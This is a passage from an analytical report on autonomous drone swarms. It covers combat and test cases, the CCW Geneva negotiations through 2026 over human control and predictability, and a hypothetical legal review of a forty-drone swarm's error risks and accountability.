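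Swarmer's design reduces the need for a continuous link. The drones communicate with one another over short-range links, which are harder to jam, and the operator can transmit to them only once a minute. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 900 metres in that time. If a family walks into the target zone just after one transmission, the order to stop may have to wait for the next. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy "can accelerate the consequences".

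Ukraine also has a system that moves only part of the control onto the drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes an operator marking an area on a map and software planning routes for a group of cargo drones so that they don't collide. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes over manually in the final minutes. The ministry says deliveries by one battalion doubled within a month. It attributes the drones' resistance to jamming partly to secure communications, so the final stage still needs a working link. Losing that link could delay a delivery, which would be much less serious than leaving nobody able to call off an attack.

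On-board software can also fail under jamming. C4ISRNET reports a trial in Alaska in which a jammed American drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in September 2026 of the danger of losing control over military AI.

### Which controllers are in use

Mines, Harpy and Phalanx all run on rules that people wrote, as did Golden Horde's playbook. The clearest pattern in the newer drones is learned recognition added to conventional guidance. Auterion's chief executive says its drones have carried out hundreds of strikes in Ukraine using automatic target recognition, and the Swarm Forge entrants had trained software to recognise vehicles. RUSI reports that Spiderweb used machine vision and autopilot software.

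Swarmer's software is harder to classify because the company's code isn't public. It could use either a short written formula or a trained network to choose a bomber based on distance, battery and bombs. None of these accounts describes a combat swarm that flies by a learned policy like the one Zhou and colleagues tested, or by a handful of insect-like rules. The drones usually plan routes and use maps, so they don't fit the definition of a minimal-cognition controller.

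The war record therefore can't show whether minimal-cognition swarms are more predictable than learned ones, since neither kind has clearly been used in combat. It gives better evidence about drones that combine conventional guidance with learned recognition. The recognition seems to have been their weak point in the June test.

### Who is telling the story

The table sets out who decided what, and where the account of it comes from.

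| Event | Drones together | What software decided | What people decided | Origin of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Formation and spacing | The group's tasks | Pentagon |
| Golden Horde, 2020 | 2 bombs | Which approved behaviour and target to choose | The playbook and target list | US Air Force |
| Gaza, 2021 | Not public | Some division of the search | Strikes, in one account | Israeli officers, through the press |
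| Swarmer, by 2025 | Usually 3, at most 8 | Route, bomber and timing | Zone and order to attack | The company and one officer |
| Russian Shahed raids | Hundreds | Flight along assigned routes | Routes and targets, in advance | Ukrainian commentary |
| Camp Blanding, 2026 | 4 | Not stated | One operator's commands | Pentagon official |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | At least 4 required | Which targets to propose | Whether to accept them | Unnamed Pentagon official |
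| Ukrainian cargo flights, 2026 | Not stated | Routes | Area and final minutes of flight | Ukraine's defence ministry |

Most of these accounts come from people who built, bought or commanded the system, and the account of the Russian raids comes from the Ukrainian side. Many outlets published the Swarmer figures, but they mostly repeat one newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces was unable to comment when Bloomberg asked about Auterion's strikes.

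Interested sources can still be right, and some of their statements go against their own interests. The Air Force admitted that its bombs went to the wrong place, and a Pentagon official described the mistaken pickups. Both failures happened in filmed tests in which nobody died. In combat, there may be no recording of a drone hitting the wrong person, and the force that launched it has little reason to publish one. The public knows in detail why Patriot shot down the Tornado because the dead were British aircrew and their government held an inquiry. No government has published a comparable inquiry into a swarm attack in Gaza or Ukraine.

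## What the Geneva talks have required of autonomous weapons

Governments publish little about what their autonomous weapons have done in war, but they have spent twelve years in Geneva discussing how people should control these weapons. By December 2026, the talks had produced non-binding guiding principles, drafts and reports, but no treaty. International humanitarian law (IHL) still applies to these weapons. The documents from the talks show which requirements rival states could accept, and negotiators will probably start from them if they ever write binding rules.

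### From meaningful control to human judgement

The members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the advocacy group Article 36, soon became common shorthand at those meetings. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The two phrases can lead to different rules, because a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas "control" suggests being able to influence the weapon afterwards.

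The eleven guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 say that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully and that people remain responsible because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They also say that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that any use is lawful. None of the eleven mentions predictability. Another principle asks states to consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, cites that principle and treats gaining humanitarian benefits from the technology as one of the main challenges.

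The Group of Governmental Experts was more specific in its 2023 report, where it called for limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later that year, states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it in response to states' comments. By November 2024, the group had provisionally agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

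The Chair's drafts combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances, so a ship's gun in an empty ocean might need less than a drone over a town. It also leaves room to argue that almost any arrangement suits its context. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, told the group in January that how the text described control mattered more than which term it used.

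### The December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 was the last draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) before the group's final year. Agreement on the text was provisional, on the understanding that no part had reached consensus until the whole text had.

The clause most relevant to predictability prohibits using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. It concerns the effects of an attack rather than each drone's movements. Users must be able to limit those effects as well as anticipate them. For example, a commander may correctly foresee that a weapon will strike every lorry on a road for a week but be unable to restrict it to military lorries. Because the requirement depends on the circumstances, a weapon might be lawful on the open sea but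 unlawful in a harbour.

Other clauses describe measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. This wording is weaker than "it is prohibited", and much of the later argument was about such verbs.

One measure is to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting its types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and the number of engagements it may carry out by itself. The draft gives no figures for these limits. Limits on area and time work best together because their effects multiply. Suppose one civilian boat an hour appears in every ten square kilometres of sea. A weapon searching 100 square kilometres for two hours would encounter about 20 boats, while one searching 25 square kilometres for half an hour would encounter one or two. A limit on engagements caps how many of those boats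 the weapon could attack by mistake.

Another measure is to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from adding a new type of vehicle to its target list in flight, but it would not rule out a neural network that finished training before launch. A program of fixed rules might not comply, since one of its rules could be "if you find nothing, double the search area". The draft doesn't define "significantly" or "mission parameters", so it is unclear whether the clause would cover a drone like that of Ren and colleagues, which learned in flight to fly more than three times as fast.

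States should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" build it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon beyond radio range could comply by shutting itself down, much as the 1907 rules require of unanchored contact mines. But a shutdown timer would not protect a school bus that arrives before it runs out. A further clause would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

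The draft also recommended realistic simulations, training, understandable displays and measures against automation bias, but it did not use the word "predictable". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January pointed out that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing.

### Four words in paragraph 39(c)

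According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also asked for traceability and explainability. Traceability usually means that people can reconstruct afterwards which data and steps led to an output, and explainability means that they can find out why the system produced it.

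This clause went further than the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate, because it applied to how the weapon itself works. A landmine might satisfy this clause but still be banned for its effects. A weapon whose software nobody understands might have predictable effects if it operated for two minutes over an empty stretch of sea, and still violate the clause because nobody could explain how it works.

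In August, the Chair suggested extending the clause to the weapon's effects and removing "adequately", which some delegations found ambiguous. Without the adverb, "predictable" could mean perfectly predictable, a standard no weapon can meet in wind and traffic. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain asked for "sufficiently", but none of them proposed a way to measure whether a weapon is predictable enough.

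The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, covers the debate on the morning of 2 September. Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear concepts and said it did not know how anyone would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but found it "problematic" to include the words without defining them. The Russian delegate did not list reliability among the unclear concepts, and had just said that one reason to test these weapons was to ensure they were reliable.

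Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. Another paragraph required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do so only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour (predictability), and that the judgement means little if the system doesn't behave that way consistently (reliability). Investigators also need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards who was responsible. Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

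Russia's point about definitions has some merit because there is no agreed way to measure predictability, but lawyers already apply terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" without numerical thresholds. Britain acknowledged, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, but said they are widely used technical terms. Ukraine, which was using such weapons in a war, said any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable system and called the clause "ordinary common sense".

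A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested a way to avoid the dispute. IHL does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but several of its rules depend on it. The delegate therefore recommended including the substance of each concept where it was needed. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate already covered much of predictability, and a duty to keep operational logs could cover traceability. The text would then keep much of the substance even if states could not agree on paragraph 39(c).

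That solution depended on keeping the ban, and the United States objected to the ban too. The American delegate said its wording was unclear and duplicated another paragraph. The United States could accept the ideas of limiting and anticipating effects but did not support "creating a new prohibition" where existing ones already applied. The ICRC and Panama saw the clause as a statement of existing law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already treats an attack as indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires; the clause added the word "anticipated". The United States has never joined the protocol, which may help explain why it examined similar language so closely.

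### The last day

On 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft and told delegates it clarified what the disputed concepts required. The draft also removed a paragraph against making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability that afternoon. Chile was concerned that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. Switzerland had already described the text as the minimum it could accept, and Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone".

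The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, summarises a *Washington Post* article published three weeks later. According to the article, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report behind closed doors on the final day. They removed the language requiring autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for people to review military targets identified by AI. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an account of the same article by the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

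The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Neither government answered its questions. Statements on the record support parts of its account. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria regretted that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Neither country named the delegations responsible or used the word "predictable".

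Russia had objected openly to "predictable" because the term was undefined. The public record is less clear about the United States' reasons. It said on 2 September that several paragraphs misstated IHL or went beyond the group's mandate, an objection that could cover a technical requirement that no IHL treaty contains. Either state could hold its position and still want predictable weapons, since an armed force has its own reasons to avoid unpredictable ones. But it may not want other states to judge its weapons by a standard it considers vague.

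### What was left

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the report a breakthrough but this paragraph a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final version requires only that they operate "together". In a network of sensors and weapons, the components that find and strike a target may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to know in advance which combination counts as the weapon system.

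Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on how precisely a person has chosen the targets. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 4 September, the Chair distinguished a category of targets from a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the people carrying out the attack have identified themselves. A system that chooses objects from within a category, such as any tank in a valley, still counts as autonomous. The case appears to be different if an officer has picked out five tanks on a screen.

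According to the Chair's remarks to the preparatory meeting, the report also affirms that IHL and "related prohibitions" apply, and it requires control and human judgement. The report's measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. France welcomed the report but listed several missing elements. The table compares the December draft with what drafts, statements and press reports show about each provision.

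| Provision | December 2025 draft | By the end of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibited | Apparently kept, since Turkey listed the paragraph on the final afternoon |
| Limit on the number of engagements | States should consider it among the limits on scale | Missing from the Chair's suggestions by 1 September |
| Restriction to military objects | States should apply it | Removed by July |
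| Changes that a weapon makes to its mission parameters | States should prevent significant ones | Limits absent, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should carry it out | Absent, according to France |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Not mentioned, then added by July | Removed on the last day, according to the *Washington Post* |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Removed, according to the *Post* and Panama |

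The limit on changing mission parameters seems to have disappeared very late. That afternoon, Turkey was still explaining that it read the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on such changes among the subjects experts still needed to discuss. The United States likewise told the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time to agree on when states should review modified systems. Neither France's list nor the Chair's summary mentions timely deactivation.

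If the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate survived, the report still covers the kind of predictability that matters most under IHL. It no longer explicitly requires the weapon itself to behave predictably. In practice, predictable effects are hard to separate from predictable behavior when a weapon searches a large area for hours, because its effects then depend heavily on what it does, but the distinction is easier to make when a commander keeps the area small and the time short.

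None of the drafts favoured fixed rules over trained networks. Only the clause on real-time learning applied to a particular kind of controller, one that learns during a mission. The explainability requirement might have favoured a controller with a dozen readable rules over a network with millions of weights, but negotiators had weakened it by 3 September.

### Control that need not be constant

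In the last week, the Chair also changed the standard of human control from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations transcript for 1 September records the delegates' reasons for caring about the order. Israel thought that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning, operating limits and the decision to activate. Britain supported the change because states control weapons in many ways, only some of which involve a person acting on the weapon directly. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human.

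Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that an air-defence system may have seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The argument is good for air defence but weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because its users may have plenty of time to call it back. Bangladesh worried that allowing "direct or indirect" control could make human involvement remote or merely procedural. According to Italy, the adopted text lets people exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly.

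Just before adoption, Turkey put on record that it did not want the text read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood "must" to reflect only obligations each state already had, and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Turkey's position on constant control is closer to the ICRC's than it may appear. The ICRC told the group that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. Turkey and the ICRC disagree about what should follow from this. The ICRC considers the limits on targets, time and area a minimum that states can't treat as optional. Canada said that the measures should depend on context and did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations.

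### What campaigners and the ICRC wanted

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended new rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people. In an August 2026 paper, it accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations and asked states to add the second of these bans. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier may be wounded or surrendering, which makes an attack on that soldier unlawful. The ICRC also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire such weapons.

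One proposal was to limit autonomous weapons' attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would make a target's legal status easier to predict, whatever controller the weapon used. It wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a tank may stand beside a hospital, and recognition software may mistake a tractor for a tank.

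Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, defines meaningful human control much as Pakistan does, saying that users need to understand how a system functions and must sufficiently limit its operation and effects. The coalition argued in September that the four disputed concepts helped the text do more than restate existing law. Like the ICRC, it wanted a ban on systems that target people, partly because biased data could make their errors fall more heavily on some groups. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger version, and warned that anything less would undo years of progress.

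Support for negotiations grew as the text developed. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. Those 66 were just over half of the convention's 128 parties, but any of the others could still block agreement.

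Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It regarded human control as important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States praised the report and proposed several more years of work, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India wanted enough time for structured discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria had already argued that another round of deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues.

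### The Review Conference

The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A Reuters report from that day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026), described both countries as likely to oppose negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

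Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty, which they wanted states to negotiate within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says that more than 100 states had been seeking a new law. The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session.

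Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration that no state has a legal duty to follow, and the mandate doesn't specify which, or what it will contain. Because the work requires consensus, states that opposed a treaty mandate can block a treaty later.

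Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement". The outcome is a small advance on the previous mandate, which allowed the group to formulate only elements of an instrument. But the CCW's record gives little reason to expect quick results. It last added restrictions on a type of weapon in 1996, when it tightened the rules on landmines. A later protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing explosives left after a war.

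### The Pentagon's directive

Until states agree on an instrument, the most specific rules for autonomous weapons may be those that governments set for their own forces. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Developers must show in realistic tests that a system functions as anticipated, even against an enemy who adapts.

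The directive also requires a system to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. This requirement is close to the Geneva clauses on duration, area and deactivation, and in some ways more exact, because it specifies what the weapon must do when it reaches a limit. But the directive is an internal policy, so the American government can change it without any other state's consent.

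In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days. According to Xinhua's account of the *Washington Post* report, several provisions of the 2023 version resemble those removed from the Geneva text, including its reliance on human judgement to check autonomous systems. The government had not published a new version by late September, so it was unclear whether American forces would keep requirements that American diplomats had reportedly helped to remove from the Geneva text.

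## Whether a swarm can meet the standard of human control

Even without a treaty, anyone who launches an autonomous swarm has to obey international humanitarian law. A hypothetical case shows what that involves. Forty drones spend 30 minutes searching an area of open country, four kilometres by five, with a farm road running through it. They may attack only one model of enemy armoured vehicle, and each drone can attack once.

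The swarm comes in two versions. One uses a dozen written rules to steer the drones and select which of them attacks, and the other uses a neural network that stopped learning before launch for both tasks. Both versions use the same trained network to recognise vehicles, so any difference between them comes from the controllers. Both also have the same monitors, which turn drones back at the edge of the box and end the mission on time. The error rates below are hypothetical.

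### One weapon or forty

Each of the forty drones fits the Geneva description of "one or more weapons" and other components "operating together", and so does the whole swarm. Aurel Sari's point on EJIL: Talk! that the parts of a networked system can change roles also applies to the swarm. If any three drones can divide the tasks of detecting, confirming and striking a target, there are 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 possible arrangements for a single attack, and nobody can know before launch which ones will occur.

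The system may also extend beyond the drones. Under the earlier wording, "functionally integrated", a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station did not count as part of the weapon. The Chair of the talks said that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. If the forty drones receive suggested search locations from a distant radar, the radar might now count as part of the weapon and need a legal review.

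Whether people assess a swarm as one weapon or as many can affect their judgement of proportionality. Forty separate attacks may each look acceptable, because each endangers few people and may destroy an armoured vehicle. But if three drones hit the same vehicle, the last two endanger anyone nearby and gain almost nothing. A commander would notice this only by assessing the swarm as a whole. Verbruggen recommends judging swarms as platforms, or systems of platforms, rather than by the standards for munitions, because swarms can take so many different actions after launch.

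Reviewing the forty drones as one weapon therefore makes sense. Written rules make this easier, because a reviewer can read how the drones divide the work. A rule that only the drone that detected a vehicle may attack it, after one other drone confirms the sighting, would cut the possible arrangements from 59,280 to 1,560. In the learned version, the division of work may exist only in the network's weights, but designers could enforce the same rule with a monitor outside the network.

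### Errors that come singly and errors that come together

To anticipate the effects of an attack, a commander needs to know how often drones will attack the wrong object, and how many are likely to do so at once. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 40 has a 1-in-100 chance of attacking the wrong object during a mission. If the drones err independently, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

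The drones might instead share a flaw. For example, the recognition network might mistake a certain kind of tractor for the armoured vehicle when the sun is low. If these conditions arise in one mission in 100, and every drone then makes the mistake, each drone's chance of making it in a given mission is still 1 in 100.

| Drones that attack the wrong object | Chance if errors are independent | Chance if all share one flaw |
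|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 99% |
| One | 27.0% | 0% |
| Two | 5.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 0.8% | 1% (all forty) |
| **Expected number** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

Over 100 missions, either kind of error would lead to about 40 wrong attacks. Independent errors would usually happen one at a time, across about 33 missions, while the shared flaw would cause all 40 in a single half-hour. The averages are the same, but the worst case matters to anyone who has to limit an attack's effects.

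Shared flaws are also harder to find in testing. Fifty missions with forty drones provide 2,000 trials for errors that occur independently in each drone, but only 50 for a flaw that affects all the drones at once. Independent errors would almost certainly appear during those missions, while a shared flaw would have a 61% chance of staying hidden.

Making the drones check one another does not help either. If three drones must agree before any of them attacks, three with the same flaw would still agree on the wrong answer one time in 100. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only about once in a million times.

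Forty copies of the same software are likely to share flaws, whether the software consists of rules or weights. An inspector may find a bad rule by reading it, as someone might have done with Patriot's criteria before 2003. But in this example the flaw is in the recognition network that both versions use, so reading the movement rules would not reveal it.

Interaction between drones can increase the number of wrong attacks. If each drone that finds a vehicle calls three others to help attack it, one mistake can lead to four wrong attacks. The chance of at least one error remains 33%, but the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.4 to as much as 1.6. The extra harm is emergent, since no rule tells the drones to attack tractors and the three helpers follow their rules correctly. An inspector could foresee this by reading the rule about helping. If the learned version behaves similarly,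 its designers would have to discover this in simulations or trials.

A swarm's predictability also depends on its surroundings. The lawyer Rain Liivoja distinguishes technical from operational predictability in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Broadly, technical predictability concerns whether a system performs as it did in tests, and operational predictability concerns whether people can foresee what it will do where they use it. If the recognition network mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, a mission during which 40 pass along the road would produce an average of 0.04 false targets. On a market day with 400 vehicles, the average would be 0.4, even though the software performed exactly as it did in tests.

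### Limits and the order to stop

Besides the monitors' limits on area and time, the operator can allow only ten of the forty drones to attack, which cuts the worst case from forty wrong attacks to ten. None of these limits depends on the type of controller.

Some effects can outlast the mission. Verbruggen warns that drones shot down by an enemy may leave unexploded munitions, which could later kill civilians or keep people off their land. If four of the forty were shot down, a half-hour attack could leave four hazards in the fields for years.

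The rule of precautions can also require people to call off an attack that has begun. Verbruggen notes that legal advisers usually assess an attack before launch, and that pilots of aircraft or single drones check the situation again before the final engagement. Delays, limited bandwidth and simple sensors make this second check harder with a swarm. Some researchers Verbruggen cites think that even aborting a mission might be difficult if a swarm starts behaving dangerously.

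Stopping a swarm's attacks should be easier than steering it, because an order such as "no more attacks" can go to every drone and doesn't depend on how the drones respond to one another. But each drone has to receive the order by radio. If each of forty drones has a 95% chance of receiving it, there is only a 13% chance that all forty do, and on average two miss it. Sending the order three times raises the chance that all forty receive it to 99.5%. These figures assume that each failure is independent, but jamming could block all three transmissions to all forty drones.

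The designers could instead make permission to attack expire every minute unless the operator renews it. Jamming would then end the attack, but an opponent could use that to stop the mission. The expiry would have to override everything else the controller does. In the version with written rules, it can be the highest-priority rule, while the learned version would need a separate monitor between the network and the weapon. The drones would still have to get home without colliding, and both versions would need separate tests of a forty-drone retreat.

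### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose one drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, three others join the attack, and the driver dies. The state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, but it is harder to hold a person responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who reasonably expected the swarm to hit only armoured vehicles may have had neither. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but that rule doesn't cover the drones' attack, because a drone can't commit a crime.

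Moral blame applies more widely. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the usual conditions for it: a person must have decided freely, with enough knowledge and ability, and must have been able to foresee the consequences. If tests had shown drones gathering around false targets and the commander had read the results, the commander could have foreseen the driver's death. If nobody had run such tests, whoever approved the swarm without them would bear more of the blame. If thorough tests had found no problem, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, although the state might still owe the family compensation.

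Verbruggen warns that using many networked machines may weaken people's sense of responsibility for the outcome, and that operators may take the blame for a system they were struggling to control. Verbruggen insists that people must remain fully accountable but questions whether it is fair to place that burden on the operator.

The answer may be to look for human control beyond the operator. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe military control as spread across several levels of command. Strategic leaders set the aims and restrictions, operational staff turn these into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the forces that carry them out. A specialist who nominates one target and leaves out others has already narrowed the commander's choice. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also quote the political scientist Neta Crawford's view that the causes of many accidental civilian deaths may lie "at the organizational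 level".

This is a realistic account of how armed forces work, and it means people can control a swarm without steering it. But when many people share control, each can blame someone else for a mistake. For the forty drones, there should be a record of who approved the software, who chose the box, who checked the road and who gave the final order.

Investigators would also need the drones' records. In the rule-based version, a log could show which rule each drone was following. In the learned version, investigators could feed the recorded sensor readings back into the frozen network and confirm that it produced the same decision, but they might not learn why it did. Either way, a drone that explodes on its target destroys its records unless it has already transmitted them.

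### The argument that limits are not enough

Jens Hälterlein argues in *The More-than-Human Biopolitics of Swarming* that neither supervision nor advance programming can remove the risk that a swarm attacks an unintended target. Because the drones affect one another, a small local change can become a large change in the group, and nobody can list all the behaviours that might result. A supervisor may not foresee the effect of an order, because it depends on the state of the swarm when the order arrives. People who set the rules beforehand have the same problem, because the rules apply to each drone, while the group's behaviour arises from all the drones together.

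More intervention might not help. According to Hälterlein, too little intervention leaves people exposed to dangerous group behaviour, while too much can destroy the adaptability that makes a swarm useful, or even cause the behaviour the operator wanted to prevent. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two early advocates of military swarming, doubted that armed swarms should be fully autonomous. They wanted someone to keep "topsight", an overview that individual members of a natural swarm lack.

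Verbruggen adds that a swarm exists physically only as separate drones, so many orders to "the swarm" work indirectly, through the drones' reactions to one another or to their surroundings. Operators will probably choose from playbooks of ready-made behaviours, which reflect what the designers intended and may not suit the mission. Verbruggen contrasts two American air-defence systems, the naval Aegis, whose commanders write specific limits for each mission, and Patriot, whose operators choose among modes that the designers programmed in advance.

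### The argument that limits can be enough

Devitt agrees that people can't supervise every fast decision but argues that they can make the important ones beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments doctors should give or withhold if the patient can no longer decide. The people responsible would work with the system in training, exercises and simulations, and then authorise certain actions within stated limits.

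Careful thought takes time, and Devitt doubts that training can speed it up much. A simulation can slow down a system that acts too fast for people to follow, or speed up one that does nothing for days. Engineers could quickly simulate many swarm missions and show commanders the range of results. The commander of the forty drones might learn that they tend to gather around one target, and block their calls for help.

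This kind of directive fits Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's account of control. People would still choose the aim, the area and the conditions, while the swarm controlled its own movements and divided the tasks among its drones.

The medical analogy is weak in two respects. A patient's directive mainly affects the patient who wrote it, but a commander's affects farmers who never agreed to it. A doctor can also notice that a directive doesn't fit an unexpected situation, whereas a drone will carry on unless someone has programmed it to detect the problem. Devitt concedes that a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

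Hälterlein's argument is also incomplete, because it shows only that the risk can't be eliminated, and no weapon eliminates it. An artillery crew can't predict where every fragment of a shell will land. IHL requires people to anticipate and limit an attack's effects sufficiently, and they may be able to do this without knowing each drone's path. However the drones interact, they can't leave the box while the monitors work, and they can't carry out more than forty attacks.

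However, the farm road is inside the box, where any mistaken attack would occur, and the limits don't protect people there from emergent behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about whether the commander could lawfully accept every outcome the limits allow, given how likely each one is. In a desert just checked for civilians, limits set beforehand could be enough for either version of the swarm. With the farm road inside the box, someone should also watch the road and be able to stop the attack. If that isn't possible, the commander should move the box or shorten the mission. If one civilian vehicle passes every minute, cutting the mission from 30 minutes to ten would reduce the number of vehicles at risk from 30 to ten.

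Neither argument depends much on how the drones' controllers were produced. Hälterlein's argument is about interaction, which occurs in both versions, and Devitt's is about limits, which monitors can enforce on both. Readable rules would still help the people who write the directive, who could then see why the drones gathered and what to change.

### What a legal reviewer could ask

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this legal review itself and doesn't have to publish it. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy. Verbruggen reported in 2019 that many states lacked adequate review procedures. It was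 also unclear whether every country in a joint European project conducted its own review.

A review might find the forty drones lawful in open country but not in a town. It doesn't approve individual attacks, so the commander would still have to judge each mission. To reach such a finding, the reviewer could ask for different evidence about each version.

| Subject | Fixed rules | Learned controller |
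|---|---|---|
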